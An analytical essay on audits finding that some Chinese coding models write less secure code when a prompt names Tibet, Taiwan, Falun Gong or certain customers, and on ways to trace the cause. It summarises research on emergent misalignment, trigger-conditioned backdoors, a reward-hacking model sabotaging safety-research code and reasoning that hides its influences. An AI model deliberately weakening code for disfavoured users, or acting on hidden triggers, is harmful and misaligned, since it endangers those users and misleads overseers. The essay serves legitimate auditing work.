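This reply attributes the effect to some names happening to occur near careless code, rather than to a region having few or inexperienced programmers. That hypothesis is coherent, and a search of public repositories could support or refute it. It also has to explain why models from different companies behave so differently. They presumably all learned from much of the same public code, but in Booz Allen's test the federal cue had a large effect on Qwen3-Coder and none on Kimi. Differences in post-training could account for that if some developers trained the bad association away and Alibaba did not, but post-training would then be a good part of the explanation.

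### Separating scarce code from political sensitivity

Tibet is a poor test case by itself because it has little public code and is also politically sensitive in China. Adding Bhutan, Taiwan and South Korea would separate these two properties. Bhutan also has little public code, while Taiwan and South Korea have a great deal, and of the four only Tibet and Taiwan are politically sensitive. The model should write less secure code for Tibet and Bhutan if scarce or poor training code is the cause, and for Tibet and Taiwan if politics is the cause.

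The published results don't fill in this grid. The Washington Post reported worse code for Taiwan, which favours a political explanation, but CrowdStrike has published no rate for Taiwan, and none of the audits included Bhutan or a similar place.

Booz Allen's mirror prompts about China and Russia come close to the right design, and a shortage of code in the training data is unlikely to explain the results. But Booz Allen measured only refusals, and a model could refuse for political reasons while making security mistakes for some other reason.

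Changing the language of the prompt is a less useful way to isolate politics than the four places, because censorship training and training data could produce the same pattern. The anoni.net community's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports results from SpeechMap, a public project that tests chatbots on controversial topics. SpeechMap found that Qwen3's open models censored criticism of China most thoroughly in Chinese, somewhat less in English and only patchily in Finnish. If the security gap comes from the same training, it might weaken in the same order. But public code rarely mentions Tibet in Finnish, so a link between Tibet and bad code in the training data should also weaken. Booz Allen ran its prompts in both Mandarin and English, but based its published findings on the English ones.

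### The same model on another computer

A provider can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights, by adding a hidden prompt or filtering the answers. Comparing copies of the same model run by different providers can reveal this. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum) found that DeepSeek's own copy of R1 stood out from other models on political questions, while Amazon's copy did not. The paper measured this deviation in two ways. The first converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured its distance from the other models' answers. The second used a language model to score features such as evasiveness. If both copies had the same weights, the difference must have come from how DeepSeek ran its service.

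CrowdStrike and Hirundo both ran the published weights themselves, so a hidden prompt on a Chinese server can't have caused the code security gaps in either study.

Instructions added by vendors might have contributed to Booz Allen's results, because the firm collected at least some of its answers through the vendors' interfaces. In one case, MiniMax M2.5's reasoning text referred to "my instructions" and quoted a rule against helping with military systems, although Booz Allen's system prompt was generic. The provider may have inserted that rule, or the model may have memorised it in training. Repeating the request on downloaded weights would show which explanation is correct.

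Running the weights privately does not rule out sabotage through training. Booz Allen states that the models it tested "did not generate backdoors", and the flaws these studies found are mostly ordinary ones that also appear in code for neutral customers. A specific flaw that appeared reliably would be more useful to an attacker, but a slight increase in ordinary mistakes would be easy to deny, so the mildness of the effect is only modest evidence against sabotage.

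### Testing the model before post-training

The most direct way to find out when a gap arose is to test the base model, as it was after pretraining and before post-training. DeepSeek has published DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1, which CrowdStrike studied, so anyone with enough hardware can run this test. CrowdStrike, Booz Allen and Hirundo reported results only for finished models.

A base model continues documents and is not good at following requests. The auditor would therefore write the beginning of a program file, with a comment such as "Login page for a community centre in Tibet" and the first line of a function, and have both models complete it. A matching file would name Bhutan, or no place at all. Post-training's contribution to the gap is then

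G(finished model) − G(base model)

Suppose the finished model's vulnerability rates are CrowdStrike's 19 percent without the cue and 27.2 percent with it, while the base model's rate is 19 percent either way. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that the cue affects the two models differently, at the 5 percent significance level, the auditor needs about 770 independent answers for each combination of model and cue, or about 3,080 in total.

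The finished model has to show a gap on these files too. If it doesn't, the comment may be too weak a cue, and the lack of a gap in the base model isn't evidence against pretraining code as the cause. If the finished model has a gap and the base model has none, the explanation based on pretraining code is probably wrong, and the only remaining data explanation is code that the developer used in post-training.

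A gap in the base model would be harder to interpret. It would show that the association came from pretraining, but a pretraining corpus contains news reports and government statements about Tibet as well as code. The model could have learned from this prose that Tibet is a place of conflict and written worse code for that reason. An investigator would need access to the corpus, or a good substitute for it, to tell whether the gap came from the prose or from bad Tibetan code in the training data.

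### A Llama model trained on DeepSeek's answers

Distillation means training one model, often called the student, on another's answers. DeepSeek made one of its students by training Meta's Llama on about 800,000 examples it had prepared with R1. CrowdStrike tested this student, DeepSeek-R1-distill-llama-70B, and wrote that the findings for R1 largely carried over, "with the smaller model often exhibiting even more extreme biases".

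Meta pretrained Llama on its own corpus, so the student never saw the code DeepSeek used to pretrain R1. If the bias came from DeepSeek's training, it must have passed through the 800,000 examples. A model therefore seems able to pick up the bias from a relatively small set of answers, without having read a large amount of bad regional code.

This doesn't entirely rule out R1's training corpus as a cause. R1 could have learned insecure patterns from regional code and then repeated them in the answers DeepSeek used to train the student model. But those answers would have to mention the regions, and DeepSeek is unlikely to have included many programming requests from Tibetan banks. Political refusals or slanted answers about Tibet seem more likely to have passed the problem to the student.

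A student model can, in principle, also pick up a trait from a teacher's outputs that show no sign of it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a model to prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. A student trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, but only when teacher and student had started from the same base model or a closely matched one. R1 and Llama have different base models, so the Llama student probably learned from the explicit content of R1's answers.

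CrowdStrike published no rates for Western models with the cues added, so there is no baseline for Llama before distillation. If the original Llama already wrote worse code for Tibet, the distilled model may have inherited the gap from Meta's corpus. That would support the data explanation, because Meta and DeepSeek could both have collected the same bad public code.

An investigator could go further and train two new students from the same Llama model, one on a broad sample of R1's answers and the other on the same sample without any answer that mentioned a sensitive place or group. If only the first developed a gap, the cause would be what R1 wrote about those places or groups. The investigator could then add back the political answers and the code separately to see which caused the gap.

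### Why CrowdStrike suspects emergent misalignment

CrowdStrike's preferred explanation draws on an experiment that found an effect in the reverse direction, with training on insecure code leading to misaligned answers on other subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied insecure code without a warning. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or recommending dangerous activities. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions. On a wider set of non-programming questions fixed in advance, the further-trained model's rate was about 6 percent.

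When the researchers changed the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a security class, training on the same answers did not produce the broad misalignment. Insecure code alone was therefore not the cause, and the model seems to have responded to the original examples' implication that the assistant quietly harms users. In another version, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a marker. That model gave misaligned answers about half the time with the marker and less than 0.1 percent of the time without it, so training can make broad misalignment depend on a few words in the prompt.

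Later experiments made the effect look less specific to code. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice gave misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports that a pattern of internal activity resembling a "toxic persona" largely controlled the behaviour, and that training on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore the model. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time, although nobody had trained it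 to.

CrowdStrike notes that Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values" and forbids content that endangers national unity. It suggests that, to comply, DeepSeek may have added training that made R1 associate names such as "Falun Gong" with something bad. Under this explanation, when such a name appears in a programming request, the model behaves badly by writing worse code. The explanation has the advantages that it requires no conspiracy, applies to Falun Gong as easily as to Tibet, and can account for the Llama student, which learned from R1's answers.

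The analogy is loose, though. Betley and colleagues trained a model to harm its users, and it became worse for everyone. DeepSeek presumably trained R1 to refuse certain topics and repeat official positions, yet R1 still wrote comparatively secure code for neutral customers. The effect CrowdStrike describes is closer to bias against customers associated with those topics than to general misalignment. gersonkroiz, who chose the effect for replication as one of the more realistic examples of misalignment, also found that it is not firmly established.

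A cleaner test would use an invented people. An investigator could train an open model on refusals and hostile statements about the "Verani of Ostrel", with no code in the training examples. No corpus would contain code by the Verani, so scarcity, inexperience and tampering could not explain a gap in security. If the model then wrote less secure login pages for Verani customers than for customers from another invented people, about whom it had learned neutral facts, the result would show that CrowdStrike's mechanism can work.

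### Removing the politics from Qwen3-Coder

In roughly the reverse experiment, Hirundo took a model with a security gap, removed its political attitudes and measured the gap again. It used Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, a small version of Alibaba's coding model. Hirundo had the model repeatedly write the same web service, in which users register, log in and store a private secret, changing only the phrase in the system prompt that described the customer.

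Hirundo collected 190 apps each for an American defence contractor, a Chinese defence contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group. Its neutral set had 380 apps, half with no named customer and half for a local football fan club. After adding an instruction to follow good security practice, it collected 70 more apps for the American contractor and 140 more for the neutral set. It then produced the same number of apps with the edited model.

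The task came from BaxBench, a test by ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar that runs each app and attacks it with ready-made exploits. Hirundo called an app hackable if at least one attack worked. This is a better measure than a language model's opinion, which the word "American" could bias. Typically, a flawed app checked whether a visitor had logged in, but not whether the secret belonged to that visitor. Static analysis missed nearly all the hackable apps. Antipov (2026) reports in *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?* that the Semgrep scanner, with a set of rules from Meta, flagged two of 1,840 apps, whereas BaxBench's attacks succeeded against 1,144.

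Antipov also gives the rates before and after the edit.

| Comparison | Original model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| Hackable: American v Chinese defence contractor | 70% v 59% | 56% v 55% |
| Leaks other users' secrets: Hong Kong group v neutral | 47% v 37% | 26% v 30% |
| Hackable, with a security instruction: American contractor v neutral | 74% v 59% | 49% v 48% |

The first comparison is the most useful published one on nationality because both customers are defence contractors and the prompts are almost equally long, so distraction by extra words should affect both. The security instruction didn't remove the American contractor's disadvantage.

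The statistical evidence for the original gaps is modest. If the apps are treated as independent, the z values are about 2.2, 2.3 and 2.1. Each passes the usual 5 percent threshold, but none reaches the z of about 2.4 needed after correcting for three comparisons. Hirundo had 12 comparisons available even before counting the security instruction, since four kinds of customer make six pairs and each pair can be compared on two kinds of flaw. But the gaps all point in the direction Hirundo expected, and for the American customer they agree with Booz Allen's result for Qwen3-Coder, so chance is an unconvincing explanation for the whole pattern.

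Hirundo edited the model with what it calls behavioural unlearning, extra training meant to remove one behaviour and keep the model's other abilities. According to Antipov, Hirundo says this training included no programming tasks and none of the customer descriptions from the experiment. On 500 questions about topics sensitive in China, the share of answers that Hirundo judged censored or slanted fell from 46.6 to 4 percent. After the edit, the three security gaps were no longer statistically significant.

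That doesn't quite show that the edit closed the gaps. A gap can pass the threshold before an edit and miss it afterwards partly by luck, so the change itself needs a test. The gap between the American and Chinese contractors shrank by 10 points, and chance alone would produce a change that large about one time in six. The same goes for the 14-point change under the security instruction, because those samples were small. The strongest evidence in the study that political attitudes affected the code is the Hong Kong gap, which changed by 14 points, from 10 points worse to 4 points better. That would happen by chance only about one time in 50.

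The edit also made code safer for customers with no political significance. Among the neutral apps, the share that leaked secrets fell from 37 to 30 percent, and with the security instruction the hackable share fell from 59 to 48 percent. Those apps should not have improved if the edit had removed only hostility to Beijing's opponents. Perhaps the extra training made the model generally more careful on this task. Hirundo could test this by giving another copy of the model the same amount of training on non-political material.

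*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports, from Hirundo's appendix, that the edited model still did significantly worse for the American contractor than for the neutral customer in one comparison. Hirundo interprets this as the effect having moved from the country to the type of organisation. Mentioning a defence contractor might make the model attempt a more elaborate app, or might simply distract it, and neither explanation requires a political attitude. The article also says that Hirundo chose this programming task because it had shown the clearest gap in a small trial of 11, so the result may be real for this web service but rare elsewhere.

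Luria writes that the study "proves the vulnerability is in the weights". This is close to true by construction, because Hirundo ran the model itself and changed only the customer, which rules out a hidden prompt. But bad code in the corpus could still be the cause, because pretraining and post-training adjust the same weights, and the finished weights aren't labeled with the stage that produced them.

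A successful edit also doesn't reveal where the model learned the association. Suppose Qwen3-Coder had learned insecure coding patterns from public code that mentioned American defence contractors. Training it to treat politically charged names neutrally could reduce the influence of such names in general, which would close the gap even though it came from code. The edit would also work if the model had learned the association from Chinese news in pretraining or from Alibaba's post-training. The Hong Kong result does suggest that the security gap depends on something connected with the model's political behaviour, which we would not expect if the only cause were a shortage of good code.

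Hirundo has a commercial interest in the result because it offers to evaluate and repair models for companies and distributes the edited model. Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, advised readers to take the study "with a grain of salt" for that reason, and noted that more than half of the apps failed even for the Chinese contractor. Uren added that Hirundo describes the earlier audits as "early evidence of backdoors", although CrowdStrike had suggested an unintended effect. Hirundo acknowledges in an appendix that the study can't determine whether anyone created the gap deliberately. Antipov wrote in late October that an independent check had cast doubt on the findings, but according to the anoni.net article, no outside replication had been found as of November 1. Hirundo has published the edited model, so others can repeat the comparison.

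### What reasoning texts can reveal

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people may look there for a motive. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a research institute in Washington, did this with CrowdStrike's study. Its *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025) argues that the vulnerabilities came from bias rather than poor training data, because they "were added only after DeepSeek's reasoning process ended".

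CrowdStrike described R1 planning a program for Falun Gong in its reasoning and then refusing to provide it, but reported nothing similar about vulnerabilities. FDD appears to have taken this observation about refusals and applied it to insecure code.

The argument would fail even if the observation were correct. A plan might include the step "check the user's password" without specifying how, and the model would choose an insecure method only when it wrote the code. A mistake learned from bad public code would then appear after the reasoning had ended, just as a politically motivated one would.

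Booz Allen gives a better example of a model's reasoning appearing alongside poor code. MiniMax M2.5 quoted its rule against military work, then complied with the request anyway. Its program tried to load six packages that don't exist, and Semgrep raised more warnings about it than about any of the model's other answers in that group of tests. Booz Allen takes this as a sign that the rule affected the code, but one answer isn't enough to establish that. The task involved air defence and missile telemetry, for which public examples are rare, so the model may simply not have known how to write the code well.

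Reasoning texts are also incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions. When a hint changed DeepSeek-R1's answer, the model's reasoning mentioned the hint only 39 percent of the time. A reasoning text that stated an intention to weaken the code would therefore be strong evidence against the data explanation, but the word "Tibet" could still have affected the code even if the reasoning never mentioned it.

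Auditors can learn more by experimenting with R1's reasoning than by reading it. They can take its reasoning for a neutral customer, insert it after a prompt that names Tibet, and have the model write the code. If the security gap disappears, the mention of Tibet was acting through the reasoning, perhaps by making the model consider fewer precautions. If the gap remains, the mention affects the choice of code directly. This would be consistent with bad regional code in the training data or a learned political association, but it would be evidence against the model planning sabotage in its reasoning.

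## Checking where the training code comes from

Bad regional code can cause a security gap only if the training corpus contains that code together with some mention of the region. DeepSeek and Alibaba keep their corpora private, but investigators can examine similar corpora that other groups have published. The largest is *The Stack v3* (2026) from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It draws on 224 million repositories, or project folders, on GitHub, the main website where programmers share code.

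Commercial developers use such corpora too. Nvidia and JetBrains have trained models on earlier versions of The Stack, according to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, calls The Stack and its successors the most influential resource for pretraining code models.

### How a code corpus is built

Most open code corpora go through similar steps, which *UltraData-Code* (2026) summarises. Hugging Face documents them in detail for The Stack v3.

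1. Collection. Hugging Face compiled its list of repositories from GH Archive, which logs public events on GitHub, and Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of source code. It downloaded the current version of each one without the history of changes. It took forks, which are copies of other people's projects, only if at least five users had given them a star, GitHub's mark of approval. The crawl ended in August 2025.

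2. Licence filter. Software dropped files whose licences restrict reuse but kept those with no licence at all. That choice has a large effect. Kaiyuanshe's *OSS Data Analytics*, part of a Chinese open-source association's annual report, found that only about 9 percent of the repositories active on GitHub in 2023 used an open-source licence. *Common Corpus* (2025), which took 283 billion tokens of code from the two earlier versions of The Stack, kept only files with permissive licences.

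3. Removal of duplicates. Programmers copy a great deal from each other. The software treats each file as a set of five-token runs and estimates how much two sets overlap:

   J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two files each have 100 different runs and share 83 of them, J is 83/117, or 0.71. Hugging Face grouped files with a J of at least 0.7 and kept one file from each group, preferring the one from the repository with the most stars.

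4. Quality filter. Simple rules remove files that contain few letters, very long lines or a notice that a program generated them. None of these rules tests whether the code is secure.

5. Removal of personal information. A small model finds names, email addresses, passwords, keys and IP addresses, and the software replaces them with placeholders.

6. Mixing. The developer of a model combines the code with other material. The corpus in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) has about 10.6 trillion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. Its code includes synthetic examples, such as programs translated from one programming language into another.

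After the first five steps, The Stack v3's training set still covers 173 million repositories, 77 percent of the original number, but it has only 14 percent of the original volume of code.

AI is also writing more of the collected code. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* points out that a 2025 GitHub crawl includes a lot of code that AI models wrote or helped write. If programmers in Lhasa and London use the same assistants, their code should grow more alike, which would leave the next model with less regional difference to learn.

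### What DeepSeek and Alibaba disclose

*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists DeepSeekCoder, an early DeepSeek coding model, among those whose developers had released the weights but not the training data. DeepSeek did outline that data, describing it as mostly public GitHub code with some English and Chinese text, and Alibaba gave a similar outline for an earlier Qwen coding model. Neither outline lists the repositories or breaks the data down by country, and both predate R1 and Qwen3-Coder, the main models in the audits.

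An outline like this leaves out most of what an investigator needs, such as how much code came from Chinese hosting sites and whether the training data included each project's name and description alongside its code.

An investigator could avoid this problem by testing StarCoder2, which Lozhkov and colleagues trained on The Stack v2 and other documented sources. They published an identifier for each source file taken from Software Heritage. The investigator could run the file-completion test for base models, comparing Tibet with Bhutan. If StarCoder2 wrote less secure code for Tibet, the investigator could search the corpus for the cause. This result would show that ordinary public code and text can produce such a gap, but it would not prove that R1 has the same problem for the same reason.

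### Where open-source developers live

Public code comes disproportionately from a few countries. In *The Geography of Open Source Software*, Wachs, Schueller and colleagues (2021) studied 1.12 million GitHub accounts that had each made at least 100 changes to public projects over two years. They used profile locations, linked Twitter accounts and email domains to place 52 percent of these accounts in a country. The United States had 24.6 percent of the located accounts, China 5.8 percent, Germany 5.6 percent and India 5.4 percent.

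Taiwan had 0.8 percent of active developers and South Korea had 1.9 percent, but each had 21 per 100,000 residents. The equal rates support pairing the two in an audit, and they make a scarcity of local code a poor explanation for why DeepSeek writes worse code for Taiwan.

Asia's share has grown since then. Among about two million developers who gave a usable location in 2023, Kaiyuanshe counted 21.1 percent in the United States, 9.2 percent in India and 8.8 percent in China. The same countries are the top three in GitHub's 2025 annual report, as summarised in It's FOSS's *GitHub's 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends*. By April 2026 India had 27 million developers on GitHub, according to IANS's *India’s developer community surges to 27 million on GitHub* (2026).

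The number of developer accounts in a country is only a rough guide to how much code it produces. The United States still contributes more than India, and many registered developers publish little. Open Source Initiative's *Trends and Insights of China Open Source Ecosystem in AI Era* reports that China has over 12 million developers, about 4 million of them active in open source.

GitHub also publishes the Innovation Graph, a set of quarterly statistics on more than 215 economies, according to its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. GitHub assigns developers to an economy by their IP addresses, which avoids relying on profiles but misplaces anyone who uses a foreign VPN. Code is also difficult to divide by country because a single repository can have authors in several countries. GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* reports that contributions sent from one economy to public repositories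 in another grew by 16 percent in a single quarter.

#### Tibet and Xinjiang

National figures are a poor guide to Tibet because developers cluster within countries. Wachs and colleagues found that the San Francisco Bay Area alone had about 3.7 percent of the world's active developers. Wachs's *OSS Geography Data* provides separate counts for regions of China, which would be a natural starting point for studying Tibet and Xinjiang.

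Kaiyuanshe's provincial ranking gives an upper limit on the number of accounts in Tibet and Xinjiang. It covers almost 150,000 accounts, including those in Taiwan and Hong Kong, which it counts as part of China. Beijing comes first with 32,982, and Anhui is fifteenth with 1,487. Tibet and Xinjiang are not in the top 15, so each should have fewer accounts than Anhui. The 19 provinces and regions outside the top 15 have only about 8,100 accounts in total, an average of about 430. Tibet has one of the smallest populations in China and is probably well below that average.

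These counts group people by where they live, so a Chinese engineer posted to Lhasa counts towards Tibet and a Tibetan programmer in India counts towards India.

#### Gitee and sanctions

A corpus built only from GitHub can miss much of China's code. Gitee, a Chinese rival, reports about 12 million users. Kaiyuanshe compared the 30,000 most active repositories on each site and found that Gitee's had overtaken GitHub's in activity by 2022, although GitHub has far more repositories outside the top 30,000. The Stack v3 omits code published only on Gitee. If DeepSeek or Alibaba collected code there, a search of The Stack would underestimate how much Tibetan code their models were trained on.

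American sanctions have also limited access to GitHub. Santilli's *GitHub* quotes a July 2019 TechCrunch report that GitHub had restricted developers in Iran, Syria and Crimea, who lost access to private repositories and paid organisation accounts. Code corpora use public repositories, so the restrictions would not have directly removed code from the corpora, though they may have pushed some programmers to other sites. The restrictions did not cover Tibet or Xinjiang, and they can't explain the gaps CrowdStrike reported.

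### How a model could connect code with a place

Researchers can locate programmers using information that models aren't trained on. *Geographic Diversity in Public Code Contributions* (Rossi, 2022) sorted the people who made 2.2 billion recorded code changes into 12 world regions, using their names, the country endings of their email addresses and their computers' time zones. Even these clues would hardly separate Tibet from the rest of China, because both officially use Beijing time. Most of the clues are also lost when Hugging Face builds its corpus.

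| Clue | What happens to it in The Stack v3's training set |
|---|---|
| Location on a developer's profile | The dataset has no field for it |
| Author and time zone of each change | The crawler doesn't download the history |
| Personal names, email addresses and IP addresses in files | Software replaces the ones it detects |
| Company or group named in a licence notice | Usually stays in the file |
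| Place names in comments, documentation and web addresses | Stay if the file passes the filters |
| Repository name | Stays in a separate field, which the model sees only if its developer adds it to the text |

A login page written in Lhasa is likely to enter the model's training data with no sign that it came from Tibet. If the page is insecure, it makes the model's code very slightly less secure for everyone.

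Suppose a volunteer in Toronto builds an events website for a Tibetan community centre, and the word "Tibetan" appears in the title, documentation and comments. If the site's login is insecure, a model trained on the code can associate that flaw with Tibet, even though nobody in Tibet wrote the code. News reports about Tibet can also shape what the model associates with the name, though they contain no code.

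The security audits most closely resemble the second case. "An industrial control system based in Tibet" describes the customer, so the best-matching training code is written for Tibetan customers. Much of that code may come from abroad, and the skill of programmers in Tibet matters only to the extent that they write software that mentions Tibet.

The preview of The Stack v3 shows a repository called "RotaractIslamabad-BestWishes", which presumably concerns the Islamabad branch of Rotaract, a club for young adults. The name connects the code with Islamabad, but the author could live anywhere.

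The arrangement of files in training data also affects what a model can learn. If each file is presented separately, a place name in the project's description may never appear near the login code. The Stack v3 keeps each repository together. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a recipe for further training between pretraining and post-training, goes further and puts the README, which introduces the project, before the code. A model trained this way might learn to predict a website's login page from text that begins "website for a Tibetan monastery". This is very similar to answering a prompt that contains a regional cue, so it makes a link between region and code security more plausible.

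The same recipe also removes licence notices, so a model trained without them would have fewer chances to associate an American defence contractor with a particular style of code.

Local languages are unlikely to help much with Tibet. BigCode's *the stack dedup*, which describes the first version of The Stack, lists the natural languages found in comments and documentation, and neither Tibetan nor Uyghur is among them. There may still be some files in those languages, but most of the text in The Stack v3 is English, so a model would learn about Tibet mainly from English or Chinese writing about it.

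### How filters change a region's share

A filter can make a region scarcer without mentioning any region. If a region's share of the corpus is s, the filter keeps a fraction r of its files, and it keeps a fraction R of all files, the region's new share is

s′ = s × r / R

Popularity filters are a likely source of such differences. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) collected GitHub code only from repositories with at least 10 stars. Even well-written code for a monastery's website has few potential users to give it stars. If one repository in 50,000 mentions Tibet, and a filter like this keeps 5 percent of all repositories but only 2 percent of those that mention Tibet, their share falls to one in 125,000.

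A star filter might also improve the average quality of the remaining regional code. If it removes abandoned exercises and keeps the few projects that many people use, the corpus will contain less code from Tibet, but that code may be no worse than average. This could weaken the data explanation, which depends on regional code being of lower quality. However, stars measure popularity, and a popular project can still have security flaws.

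Removing duplicates also favours popular projects. If the Toronto volunteer copies a login page from a well-known template and changes only the title, the software will probably keep the template's copy. The corpus then loses a file that connected Tibet with that code. Only files that differ enough from the original remain, so the volunteer's own additions, good or bad, could make up a larger share of the Tibet-related training data.

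Some quality filters remove files of the kinds most likely to name a place. Organisations often put their names and addresses in the HTML of their websites, but Lozhkov and colleagues used only 5.2 million of the 90.2 million deduplicated HTML files in The Stack v2 to train their largest model, a reduction of 94 percent. Markdown, the format of most README files, lost less than 2 percent, so project descriptions are more likely than web pages to preserve a regional link.

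Language filters can be more direct. Lozhkov and colleagues also collected pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, and removed Markdown files with non-English text from them. This filter would remove a project description written in Chinese or Tibetan but not one written in English. They list no such rule for their main collection of source files.

In *AboutMe* (2024), Lucy and colleagues tested whether common filters for web text treat regions differently. They paired the "about" page of each English-language website with another page from the same site. The "about" page indicated who had created the site and where they were from, and they checked which of the other pages the filters would remove. They found that filters meant to keep English text can fail to recognize English from some parts of the world.

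An investigator could do something similar for code with The Stack v3. Hugging Face has published the corpus before and after quality filtering, with each repository numbered the same in both versions. Project descriptions could take the place of "about" pages. Comparing the number of repositories that mention Tibet, Bhutan or Ohio before and after filtering would give r for each place, and reading a sample of the lost files would show which rule removed them.

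### Estimating how much code mentions Tibet

The full version of The Stack v3 lists 43.9 billion files but leaves out the contents of 28.3 billion, mainly because they are binary, very large or not in a recognised programming language. A rough calculation can show how many of the remaining files might teach a model to associate Tibet with insecure code.

| Step | Assumption | Files left |
|---|---|---|
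| Files with contents | 43.9 billion minus 28.3 billion | 15.6 billion |
| Written in Tibet | Tibet has 100 of the roughly 149,600 accounts in Kaiyuanshe's provincial count, China has 8.82 percent of the world's accounts, and every account writes the same amount | 920,000 |
| In a repository that mentions Tibet | 5 percent | 46,000 |
| Handling logins, passwords or database searches | 2 percent | 920 |

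Only the first row and China's share come from published counts. The figure of 100 accounts and the last two percentages are guesses. If Tibet had 1,487 accounts, the most that Kaiyuanshe's ranking allows, the final figure would be about 13,700 files. That is still far fewer than the 312 million files that would handle such tasks in the whole corpus, if 2 percent of all files do.

Code from outside Tibet could easily outnumber these files. If one file in 50,000 belongs to a repository that mentions Tibet but comes from somewhere else, there are 312,000 such files, of which about 6,200 handle logins, passwords or database searches. People outside Tibet would then have written nearly seven such files for every one written there. The ratio depends on a guess, but it shows that the quality of code from Tibet might have little effect on what a model learns about "code for Tibet".

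Hugging Face lets users query the contents of the corpus, so an investigator can replace most of these guesses by searching. The search should include "Tibet", "Lhasa" and their Chinese and Tibetan equivalents, then the corresponding terms for Bhutan. A raw count of matches would be far too high, because many websites have a menu of provinces or countries. A Chinese address form has to list Tibet, for example, but that would not teach a model to treat Tibetan customers differently.

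The investigator would therefore have to read a random sample of the results and separate software written for Tibetan users from menus and other lists. If a sample of 400 included 20 examples of such software, the investigator could estimate that it makes up about 5 percent of all the results, with a margin of error of roughly two percentage points. The investigator would then need to compare the security of that software with that of similar projects elsewhere.

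## Checking whether insecure training code leads to insecure output

Poor code written for Tibetan customers could explain a security gap only if models learn to write insecure code from their training data. Many researchers assume they do. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* traces the problem to pretraining data, because insecure patterns are common in public repositories. Training corpora certainly contain insecure code, and models produce it, but to show that one causes the other, researchers have to train the same model with and without the flawed code.

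### How much training code is insecure

Some files in a corpus are old copies that their programmers later fixed. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) looked for such files in The Stack v2 by matching each file with an archive of the histories of nearly all public projects. They then checked whether a later version existed and how the programmer had described the change. Of the 87 million files in the most heavily filtered version of the corpus, about 10 percent had a newer version, and about one in seven of those had received a bug fix. For 19,944 files, the description of the change named an entry in the CVE list, a public register of known vulnerabilities in particular products.

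That is only about one file in 4,400, but the true share of vulnerable files must be much higher. A flaw gets a CVE number only if somebody finds and reports it, which happens far more often with widely used software than with a community centre's website. Comparing regions by counting CVEs could therefore make obscure local code look safer than popular code simply because nobody had examined it.

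Scanners produce higher figures. In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) ran Semgrep on 4.4 million Python functions from The Stack. It flagged 5 percent of them, but only a fifth of those, or about 1 percent of the total, had security problems. More typical problems were opening a file without specifying the text encoding or setting no time limit on a web request. In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) ran Bandit on about 114,000 Python functions from another GitHub collection, and it flagged 6 percent. Improta and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found problems in 39 to 97 percent of functions, but its tool counted bad indentation and long lines.

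Improta and colleagues inspected 400 of Semgrep's warnings by hand and judged 98 percent to be correct. False alarms were therefore rare, but the check did not measure how many flaws Semgrep missed. Scanners can miss most flaws. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which people found the expected weakness in 74 percent of a set of AI-written programs, while CodeQL found it in 18 percent.

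Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, report an even larger shortfall. They used a mathematical solver to find inputs that would make 90 programs fail, and six standard scanners caught only two of those programs. Blain and Noiseux founded the company that makes the detection tool. Their overflow check also assumes 32-bit arithmetic, so some of the failures might not occur on a modern 64-bit computer. However, they reproduced six of seven selected flaws by running the code.

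A scanner that misses flaws can still give a fair comparison between regions if it misses the same share in each. If 10 percent of one region's files and 5 percent of another's are vulnerable, a scanner that catches a quarter of the vulnerable files in each will report 2.5 and 1.25 percent, still a two-to-one ratio. The comparison is misleading if the scanner works better on one region's code. For example, a region whose programmers mostly write C could look safer than one whose programmers mostly write Python because the scanner misses more of the flaws in C. The investigator should compare files in the same programming language that do the same job, and have people check some of the files that the scanner didn't flag.

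### How often models repeat the flaws

The best-known early test is *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), by Pearce and colleagues. As Morkonda and colleagues describe it, GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, had to complete unfinished C and Python programs at points where a programmer might easily introduce a well-known weakness. The study used 89 scenarios covering 18 kinds of weakness, and about 40 percent of the resulting programs were vulnerable. That was much higher than most people expected of a commercial product, but the scenarios were chosen where mistakes were likely, and we can't tell from this result how often human programmers would have failed at the same points.

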